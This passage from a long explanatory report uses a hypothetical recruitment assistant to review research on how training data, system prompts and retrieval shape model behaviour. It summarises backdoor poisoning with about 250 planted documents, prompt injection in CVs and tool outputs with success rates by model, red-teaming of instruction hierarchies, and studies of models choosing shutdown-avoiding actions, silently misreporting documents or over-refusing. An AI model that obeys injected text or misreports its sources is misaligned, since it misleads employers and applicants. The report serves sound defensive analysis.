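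- An audit of public code found 19,944 files whose later versions fix known security holes. This establishes that models may learn from insecure code, but not that they write insecure code as a result.
- A study of poorly structured output blamed uncurated public code without testing the explanation.

Even where an experiment establishes the cause, the effect can be small. In another of the reviewed studies, cleaning syntax errors out of the training data reduced the share of invalid programs from 7.13 to 6.68 per cent, so most of the invalid output had other causes. Models also do not simply reproduce the average quality of their data. One comparison found that generated code handled unexpected inputs at least as well as human code in 94.2 per cent of cases.

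Later training can reduce these flaws. In one study, models trained on a hand-checked set of security fixes wrote safer and more correct code than models trained on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. It is less clear whether such training removes the tendency to write insecure code or only makes it appear less often.

The recruitment assistant as described writes no code and calls two fixed tools. If the company let it write its own database queries, it might paste an applicant's name straight into the query text, an old and common mistake that lets a specially written name change what the query does. The company can avoid this inherited flaw by keeping the fixed tools.

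### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as admitting mistakes or hiding them. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model told that it is an AI assistant behaves like the AI systems described there.

They trained four versions of the same model on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version received ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The other two received the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios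 with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of the scenarios, 2,671 were drawn from articles and resembled situations in the synthetic documents. The remaining 1,503 were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
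|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is more informative because it shows that the models given good examples learned more than the answers to particular scenarios, and that bad examples did harm only in the situations they depicted.

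All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the article scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training reduced the difference but did not remove it. The timing of the documents mattered little. When the team added them only in the last 1 per cent of the training before post-training, the final model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were present throughout.

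Post-training also reversed the order of two models, so that the one trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. This complicates any use of a provider's data summary, because a deployer that learned that a corpus contained many such stories could not predict even whether they would make the finished model more or less misaligned.

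The study establishes cause more firmly than studies that examine only outputs, but in a narrow setting. The team trained each version once, so it could not measure how much two identical runs would differ. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than working through a long task with tools. The post-training involved no reinforcement learning, which leading providers now use heavily, and its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the model. More extensive or better-targeted post-training might reduce the differences further.

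A disposition could affect whether the recruitment assistant reports the failure or invents a plausible score when the database returns an empty file for one of the forty applicants. A disposition towards flattery could lead it to move a candidate up the list after a manager mentions liking them. If descriptions of AI affect how a model acts as an AI, descriptions of older workers or returning parents may also affect how it judges those applicants, though the experiment did not test this.

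### Planted behaviours

Unlike the influences described so far, which can arise without anyone intending them, a backdoor is deliberate. An attacker places documents in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Much pretraining text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so it matters how many documents an attack requires. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to attack.

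Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training set grow. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training set to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

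For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. At 0.1 per cent, the share used in an earlier experiment, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. So few documents are also hard to find by sampling a public corpus, since an auditor who read a random thousandth of it would miss all 250 about 78 per cent of the time.

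The team measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 points on their scale meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks exceeded 200. An attack that made the model switch from English to German also depended on the number of planted examples, not their share. The same was true of an attack during fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that lets outsiders contribute to its fine-tuning set therefore can't rely on a large number of good examples to prevent a few bad ones from affecting the model.

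The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant at their scale. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Hu, Hu and colleagues later reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that planted behaviour could survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters without showing up in ordinary capability tests.

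In the recruitment assistant, a backdoor might raise the rank of any applicant whose CV contains a certain phrase. The experiments above did not demonstrate this attack. Unlike an instruction hidden in a CV, the phrase could look innocent, so a filter that searches applicants' documents for commands would not catch it. The company's test CVs would reveal the backdoor only if one happened to contain the phrase.

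## How far does a system prompt hold a model to its instructions?

If the recruitment company wants its assistant to disregard career breaks, the easiest step is to add an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction takes effect with the next request and requires no training. How often the assistant follows the instruction depends partly on the model and partly on the rest of the context.

### Text with a role marker

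The software around a model collects the context as a series of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. It joins them into one sequence of tokens and puts a marker before each message to show its role. The system prompt is the message with the system marker, and the model receives it again with every request.

The markers are tokens like any others and don't themselves make the model obey. A model gives more weight to the text after the system marker only if its post-training taught it to. Some formats have no system marker. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, so the software adds the system prompt to the user's message. If the recruitment company moved its assistant to that model, the company's instructions and the recruiter's would arrive in the same user message, with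 equal rank.

### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that the provider trains into the model. The original version ranked system messages first, user messages second and the results of tool calls, which it treated as untrusted, third (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026, *IH-Challenge*). OpenAI has since added a "developer" role between system and user. System messages carry OpenAI's own rules, and companies that build on the model write the developer message. On an OpenAI model, the recruitment company's system prompt would therefore rank second, below instructions that the company may never see.

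Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role i. Going through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the company's prompt requires a reason for every ranking. If a recruiter asks for the answer in German, the model should give its reasons in German. If the recruiter asks for names only, no response satisfies both instructions, so the model should ignore the request and still give reasons. Read literally, the rule also lets the model obey an instruction in a CV, such as a request to mention the applicant's website, as long as it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority instruction. Other researchers are stricter and give instructions in tool outputs no authority.

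OpenAI's newer training method uses reinforcement learning. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as "answer only Yes or No", and a short program that checks whether the response complies. During training, a second model writes the conflicting lower-priority message. It tries several versions and learns which ones get the first model to break the high-priority instruction, so the conflicts get harder as the first model improves. The tasks are easy, so a failure usually means that the model ranked the instructions wrongly, not that it was unable to follow them.

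A model can score well on such tasks by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the team added harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. When the team left these requests out, average resistance to conflicting instructions rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but a helpfulness score fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. A recruitment assistant trained without such requests might refuse to discuss an applicant's dates of employment because they look like personal data.

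With the full set of tasks, the share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini resolved correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, averaged over 16 benchmarks. On OpenAI's internal tests, the score rose from 83 to 95 per cent for conflicts between developer and user, which matter most to a deployer, and stayed at 86 per cent for conflicts between system and developer.

OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. They had many attempts at each task and could refine their approach:

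| Model | Tasks on which attackers succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the new training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the new training, with the same model checking each answer | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The gap between the two columns matters for the recruitment assistant. An applicant usually submits one CV and doesn't see the result, so this case is closer to a single attempt. A recruiter who wants a different ranking can rephrase the request as many times as they like.

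A fixed test can make this protection look complete. Training raised the model's score from 44 to 100 per cent on an internal set of instructions planted in tool outputs, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. When OpenAI trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate rose as its training continued.

The training slightly lowered the model's performance on some measures. Scores in mathematics and science held steady, but the model's answers beat those of the older o1 model 66 per cent of the time, down from 71, and a user preference score fell from 46 to 40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports these figures under the heading "No capability regressions". OpenAI describes the trained model as internal, so a customer cannot tell from these results how well any particular OpenAI product ranks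 its instructions.

### How well current models keep to the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, offers a broader comparison. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In the rest, a tool's output contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

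| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models could do the tasks, since in control scenarios without a conflict they succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time in the system-prompt tests and 98.3 per cent in the tool tests. Grok 4.20 followed system prompts about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but obeyed more than a third of the instructions in tool outputs, so a deployer needs to check both columns. Open-weight models scored an average of only 55.5 per cent on tool outputs, against 79.3 for closed ones. A company that wants to run the model on its own machines therefore has to choose carefully, although there are good open-weight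 options, such as Gemma 4 31B.

If one in a hundred of the company's 5,000 applicants a year hid an instruction in a CV, about 15 of those 50 instructions would work at the average rate. With GPT 5.4, one or two would. The benchmark's scenarios are not a sample of real CVs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the choice of model matters.

Models also follow some kinds of instruction more reliably than others. In the system-prompt tests, they kept to their permitted topics 97.1 per cent of the time. They respected a ban on one particular tool in 89.5 per cent of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2 per cent. When instructions were planted in tool outputs, models resisted 94.0 per cent of attempts to make them take an unauthorised action, such as closing other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4 per cent of attempts to make them misreport the information they had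 just read. On these figures, the recruitment company is more likely to get a false summary of a CV than an unauthorised invitation, and the false summary is harder to notice.

Better wording helps, though unevenly. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance against direct user requests from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. For tool outputs, a detailed warning raised average compliance from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent. That warning raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only from 31.6 to 35.2, so a prompt's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

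In some models, the system role even has the opposite of its intended effect. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight open-weight models pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, for example to reply in structured data and to reply in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then repeated the test with both in the user's message. The difference in how often the model followed the first instruction measures the effect of the system role:

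- For Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B, it raised compliance by 19 to 45 percentage points.
- For two other Gemma models, it made almost no difference.
- For two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of conflicts, although every model followed at least 94 per cent of the instructions when there was no conflict. The conflicts concerned format, wording and style, so the results may not carry over to rules about safety or fairness. A company that plans to use a small open-weight model can easily repeat the test by trying an instruction in both the system prompt and the user message to see which position works better.

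The study also found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity predicts which of the conflicting instructions the model will follow. A simple classifier given that activity predicted the outcome with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for one given only the instructions and their phrasing. On four types of conflict, the researchers raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent by altering the activity, which only a deployer that has the weights can do.

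### Long tasks and detailed prompts

Most of these tests use a single request. The recruitment assistant may read forty CVs before it writes a ranking, and by then its instructions are far back in the context. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, measured the effect of distance by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user request that conflicted with it. Failures generally became more frequent with distance. The most extreme case was a small artificial test in which the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and the user later asked for French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7 per cent after one exchange to zero after eight.

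Kariyappa and Suh then read the models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. Sometimes a model overlooked the instruction, which happened more often in long conversations. Sometimes it identified both instructions but ranked them wrongly. In other cases the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the answer did not follow it, as when a model wrote that it must not reveal an access code and then revealed it. These diagnoses are approximate because the written reasoning may not include everything that determined the answer.

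In the English-only test, the model detected almost every conflict and every violation when the researchers asked directly, even in conversations where it failed to comply. The researchers therefore had models check for conflicts or review their own drafts. On rule-following tasks, the better check reduced failures by 81 to 99 per cent, depending on the model. With GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86 per cent against fixed attacks but only 45 per cent against attacks that adapted to the defence. Such a check is only a steering control, but it could be worthwhile in the recruitment assistant, where delaying a ranking by a few seconds does little harm.

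A model can also fail to follow a system prompt when nothing conflicts with it, because the prompt asks for a lot. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested requirements nested inside one another. "Hierarchical" in its title refers to this nesting, not to the ranking of roles. A recruitment prompt might ask for a report with one section per applicant, two reasons in each section, and a phrase from the CV in each reason. Of 606 real prompts that specified an output format, 68 per cent contained at least one nested level.

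Across 600 test prompts with up to three levels of nesting, the best of seven leading models produced a fully correct answer only slightly more than half the time, and accuracy fell sharply as the nesting got deeper. One missed requirement fails the whole answer, so a model that meets each of ten requirements 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten in only 48 per cent of answers. The company could avoid much of the problem by asking the model to assess one applicant at a time and using ordinary software to assemble the report.

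### Why a low failure rate does not become zero

Better training has clearly reduced failures. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it cannot eliminate them as long as the unwanted behaviour keeps some probability, however small. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats a model P as a mixture of an unwanted pattern of behaviour P₋ and a well-behaved remainder P₊:

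P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the unwanted pattern before the model has read any context. Each sentence of context then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If a sentence is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely under the unwanted pattern as under the rest, it multiplies the odds of the unwanted pattern by e. After n such sentences,

odds = α/(1 − α) × eⁿ

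If α is one in a million, 14 sentences bring the odds to roughly even, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Training that made the pattern a thousand times rarer would raise that number only to 21, because the odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

The main theorem generalises this calculation. Let β be the least amount by which a sentence typical of the unwanted pattern shifts the logarithm of the odds on average, so β = 1 in the example. There is then always a text of at most

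(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average behaviour is as bad as the limit set for the unwanted pattern, to within a margin ε. Behaviour scores run from −1 to 1. With α at one in a million, β at 1 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 18 sentences.

A system prompt counts as evidence against the unwanted pattern in the same calculation. Each sentence that is unlikely under that pattern lowers its odds, but not to zero. In a second theorem, the length of text that is sure to outweigh a system prompt grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length, so a longer prompt gives more protection, but never complete protection. When Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, a standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

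Treating the model as a mixture is a harmless assumption, because any probability distribution can be written that way. A more demanding assumption is that the two patterns stay distinguishable. However long the context becomes, each further sentence typical of the unwanted pattern must shift the odds by at least β on average. The unwanted pattern must also remain bad in every context. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 for Llama models, which would make the texts much shorter than in the example. But nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. Training in the instruction hierarchy might also weaken the assumption that the patterns stay distinguishable. If a model learns to give less weight to text from users and tools, further sentences from them may stop shifting the odds. The paper predates that training and does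 not test this.

The theorem also gives no failure rate for ordinary use, because it guarantees only that a harmful text exists, not that anyone will write it. If every sentence in an honest CV is e (about 2.7) times less likely under the unwanted pattern, 14 sentences reduce the odds of that pattern from one in a million to about one in a trillion. But the company cannot argue that a behaviour is impossible because it never appeared in tests, especially when applicants write much of the context.

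### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

A system prompt can also fail when nobody is attacking it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested instructions against discrimination in conditions close to those of the recruitment assistant. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Each prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

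In a simple setting, the instructions appeared to work, and differences between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer would include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a request to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, consistently favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some individual combinations produced gaps of 15 points.

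The company could not easily have predicted which prompts would cause trouble. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the prompt asked the models to reason first, but returned when it told them to be highly selective. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text was causing the bias, but removing it left the bias about the same.

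The models' explanations did not reveal the problem either. In one setting, changing the signs of race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The recruitment assistant's system prompt asks for reasons, which help a recruiter check facts against the CV but, on this evidence, do not protect against discrimination.

The main results all include an anti-bias instruction, so they measure the bias that remained, not how much the instruction removed. The prompts typically lacked a detailed job description, and the study did not cover age, disability or other groups. Karvonen and Marks found that, on open-weight models, it worked better to neutralise the parts of the model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender. This method kept the gaps below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to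 3.7 points. Like the work on Llama-3.1-8B, it requires access to the model's internals.

Newer models may start from a smaller bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared decisions on 24,024 pairs of profiles with distinctively Black and white names, using 14 models released up to April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender.

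This audit found the same direction of bias in recent models as Karvonen and Marks did, but its short system prompt contained no anti-bias instruction, and its job postings gave the employer's name and location without describing the company's culture. GPT-5.4-mini's good result therefore comes from the kind of simple setting in which the earlier models also looked fair. It does not show that an anti-bias instruction would still work once the company added its own hiring policies.

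The direction of the bias can also change with the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for résumés with identical work histories. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Part of the gap came from the wording, which described male applicants as "decisive", for instance, and female applicants as "empathetic". *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, notes that the language of a job advertisement may also affect the direction. An assistant could therefore favour women when it shortlists and men when it suggests pay, even under a single instruction to treat both equally. The company has to test each output it plans to use with its real prompt and policies.

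### What a deployer may claim

The wider research on system prompts is similarly mixed. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. In some, stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less common. In others, models followed their developers' built-in values more reliably than values a user specified, or the system prompt itself introduced bias. The review lists claims without pooling the measured effects, so it gives no estimate of the average benefit. It does not cover the 2026 benchmarks, but the wide differences between models in those benchmarks also suggest that results depend on the circumstances.

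Neumann and colleagues separate two assumptions behind governing AI through prompts. The first is that a prompt reveals what the system is meant to do, and the second is that writing a rule into the prompt makes the system follow it. The recruitment company can rely on the first assumption. It can show an auditor the dated prompt telling the assistant to disregard career breaks, which is good evidence of what the company intended.

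For the second, the company needs measurements. It could defend the claim, for example, that with a named model version and a given prompt, the assistant supplied reasons in 1,990 of 2,000 test rankings, in contexts as long as those it handles in practice. If some of the test CVs contained planted instructions, the company should report those results separately, because how a model behaves with cooperative users predicts little about its resistance to hostile text. Such a claim lapses if the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt and the company doesn't repeat the tests.

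The company should not cite the prompt's instruction to be fair as evidence that the assistant is fair. It also cannot rely on the prompt to rule out unapproved invitations, so the software has to enforce that limit. A sentence in the prompt forbidding them is still worth keeping because it reduces the number of attempts the software has to block.

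## Does controlling the retrieval corpus control the answers?

The recruitment company owns the hiring policies in its retrieval corpus and can govern them much as it governs its table of applicants, so it controls what the model can read. But the model interprets the passages with weights the company did not train, and it can misread them, ignore them or answer a question they don't cover.

### From a document to an answer

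Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages short enough for several to fit into the model's context. In *DeclineCraft*, for example, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters. The software then indexes the passages, usually by storing their words for keyword search and computing an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a recruiter asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it and inserts the top few into the context, and the model then writes its answer.

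| Step | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | An owner reviews each document before admission, and the system records who added it and when | A cut separates a rule from its exception |
| Indexing | Each passage carries a version number and an expiry date; deletion removes the passage and its embedding | Nobody marks the old version as expired |
| Ranking | The search considers only passages that this user may read | The passage that matters ranks sixth, and the model receives five |
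| Inserting | A log records which passages and versions entered the context | The right passage arrives among others that resemble it |
| Answering | The model must cite a passage for each claim | The passage does not support the claim |

Someone has to review documents before they enter the corpus because search software ranks passages by how closely they match a question, not by whether they are true. In May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, advice that *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) traces to a joke in a forum thread. Expiry dates also matter, because last year's policy on references matches a recruiter's question as well as this year's does.

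Darapaneni and colleagues compare three ways to check each user's access rights. The company can label every passage and have the search filter on the labels, keep a separate collection for each group of readers, or search everything and drop forbidden passages before the model receives them. They consider the last method insufficient on its own for regulated data, because the search has already fetched the forbidden text and only one filter keeps it from the model. Embeddings need the same protection as the documents, since researchers have reconstructed most of a text from its embedding.

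These checks enforce limits on what enters the context. If the search cannot return the file on salary bands, the model cannot quote from it, however a recruiter words the question. It is less certain how the permitted passages will affect the answer, but the log helps to show where an error arose. Suppose the assistant says applicants may name a relative as a referee, which the policy forbids. If the relevant passage never reached the context, the company should check how the documents were split and ranked. If the passage was there, the fault lies with the model or the prompt. Darapaneni and colleagues tested a similar rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, and it identified the planted cause in 91 per cent of them.

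In the Minecraft test, the search found the right passage for 91 per cent of the 700 questions that the wiki could answer. Retrieval raised the models' average accuracy from 24.3 to 68.5 per cent, so the corpus had a large effect. Missing passages explain at most 9 points of the remaining 31.5-point shortfall. In the other cases, the model had the right passage but still gave a wrong answer, a partial one or none.

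### When a passage contradicts the training

If the corpus contains a new ban on asking about previous salaries, the company wants the model to follow the ban rather than the older career advice in its training data. But if a typing error in another policy gives applicants 41 days to accept an offer instead of 14, the company would want the model to flag the figure. Researchers call such disagreements knowledge conflicts and measure which source a model follows.

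*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, using documents with altered answers. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 per cent. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90 per cent of the time.

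The size of the error mattered too. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It accepted the correct figure, 30 mg, from a document, and also accepted an incorrect 45 mg, but it went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A model is therefore likely to repeat a plausible error such as 41 days.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave newer models a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

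| Model | Sentence placed before the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column appears to leave out replies that gave neither answer, which made up about a quarter of DeepSeek V3's replies in the middle test. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. A recruitment company that includes "answer only from the policies below" in its prompt can therefore expect current models to repeat the policies, including the typing error.

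These figures don't show that models have become easier to mislead since 2024. Without the sentence, the five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so they often lacked the knowledge to reject it. Wu and colleagues' figures for wrong documents cover only questions that the model could answer. Models were also misled less often about well-known facts. After first answering on its own, Claude switched to the sentence's answer on 95.3 per cent of obscure facts but 71.7 per cent of well-known ones. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts do not transfer reliably to working systems.

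An instruction to trust the documents settles every conflict in advance, whichever source is right. Pham and Tran argue that no such fixed rule suits every corpus. Let π be the share of passages that give the right answer, S(1) the rule's average score on right passages and S(0) its score on wrong ones. Its overall score is then

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong one lost 100 and an abstention scored zero. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the passage or let the model choose whether to follow it scored 64 to 72 on right passages and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. A method with scores of 70 and −65 would average 63 points on a corpus in which 95 per cent of the passages are right, but 43 if only 80 per cent are. Methods that relied on the model's memory lost less on wrong passages but missed much of the benefit of right ones.

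Pham and Tran also found that the amount of disagreement between the passage and the model's training does not indicate which is right, so someone has to supply π. The company can estimate π by checking a sample of passages against the approved policies, and it should do so separately for any source it reviews less strictly, such as web pages. Pham and Tran's system, which takes π as a setting, scored 45.3 overall with the Qwen model, against 29.4 for the best alternative. Its advantage disappeared on questions the model could not answer from its training, and the experiments used entries from a knowledge database, which are tidier than hiring policies.

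Post-training can add a different kind of conflict, in which the model misreports a passage whose content it has learned to avoid. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, and asked models to summarise them. One version agrees with what the models learned in training and the other contradicts it. A faithful summary would report the claim either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 99 per cent of the documents that agreed with its training and 66.7 per cent of those that contradicted it. A system prompt asking for helpfulness changed this gap by no more than 5 points in almost all models.

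A refusal is easier to notice than a silently reversed claim. On sensitive subjects such as health and social bias, Claude refused to summarise 46.6 per cent of the contradicting documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3 per cent. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9 per cent. Its rate was 6.2 per cent before it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which suggests that post-training caused the increase.

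The effect seems to be small for ordinary data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn database entries into sentences, and false entries lowered faithfulness by only 0.049 on a five-point scale. Most hiring policies are closer to this kind of data. The company should look more carefully at rules that resemble something post-training discourages. For example, if a women's refuge lawfully reserves a post for women, the assistant might soften that rule or leave it out. Neither study tested hiring policies, but the company can check by asking the assistant to summarize its most sensitive rules.

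### When the passages do not settle the question

A passage can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the answer can be inferred from it. They found that when the context was insufficient, strong models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that models answered between 13 and 57 per cent of questions with insufficient context, depending on the model and the dataset.

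Thakur and colleagues set a harder test, with questions that neither the corpus nor the training data should cover. They froze their copy of the wiki at 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions about features that the wiki described only later. The right response was to admit that the information was missing. The 27 models, some of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, did so on average for 17.1 per cent of the questions without retrieval and 56.4 per cent when given five passages.

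Many of the other responses stated that the thing asked about did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which the game has since added, Qwen3 32B answered that it was not a recognised item and would give no protection. A recruitment assistant could make the same mistake with a new type of work permit. If the corpus describes only older permits, the assistant might tell the recruiter that the new one is not valid, and the company would turn away an applicant who has the right to work.

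Better search did not solve this. When the models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, they admitted missing knowledge for only 46.4 per cent of the questions, while their accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Adding both query rewriting and a second ranking step lowered the abstention rate for all 12 models tested. One model at first correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then fetched a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but it shows that a company that improves its search should remeasure abstention as well as accuracy.

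Larger models answered more questions correctly but were no better at abstaining when they could not answer. Fine-tuning a small model to abstain raised its abstention rate from 35.7 to 89.3 per cent, but the model then attempted only 43.6 per cent of the questions it could have answered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that prompting small models to abstain did not work when a passage was misleading. The figures from the Minecraft test may be somewhat pessimistic, because the prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the policies may be incomplete takes little effort.

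### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers put far more work into their documents than most companies can. Thomson Reuters says more than 650 qualified lawyers write and maintain the collection behind its tool Ask Practical Law AI. Its competitor LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by hand-grading answers to 202 preregistered legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for.

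| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
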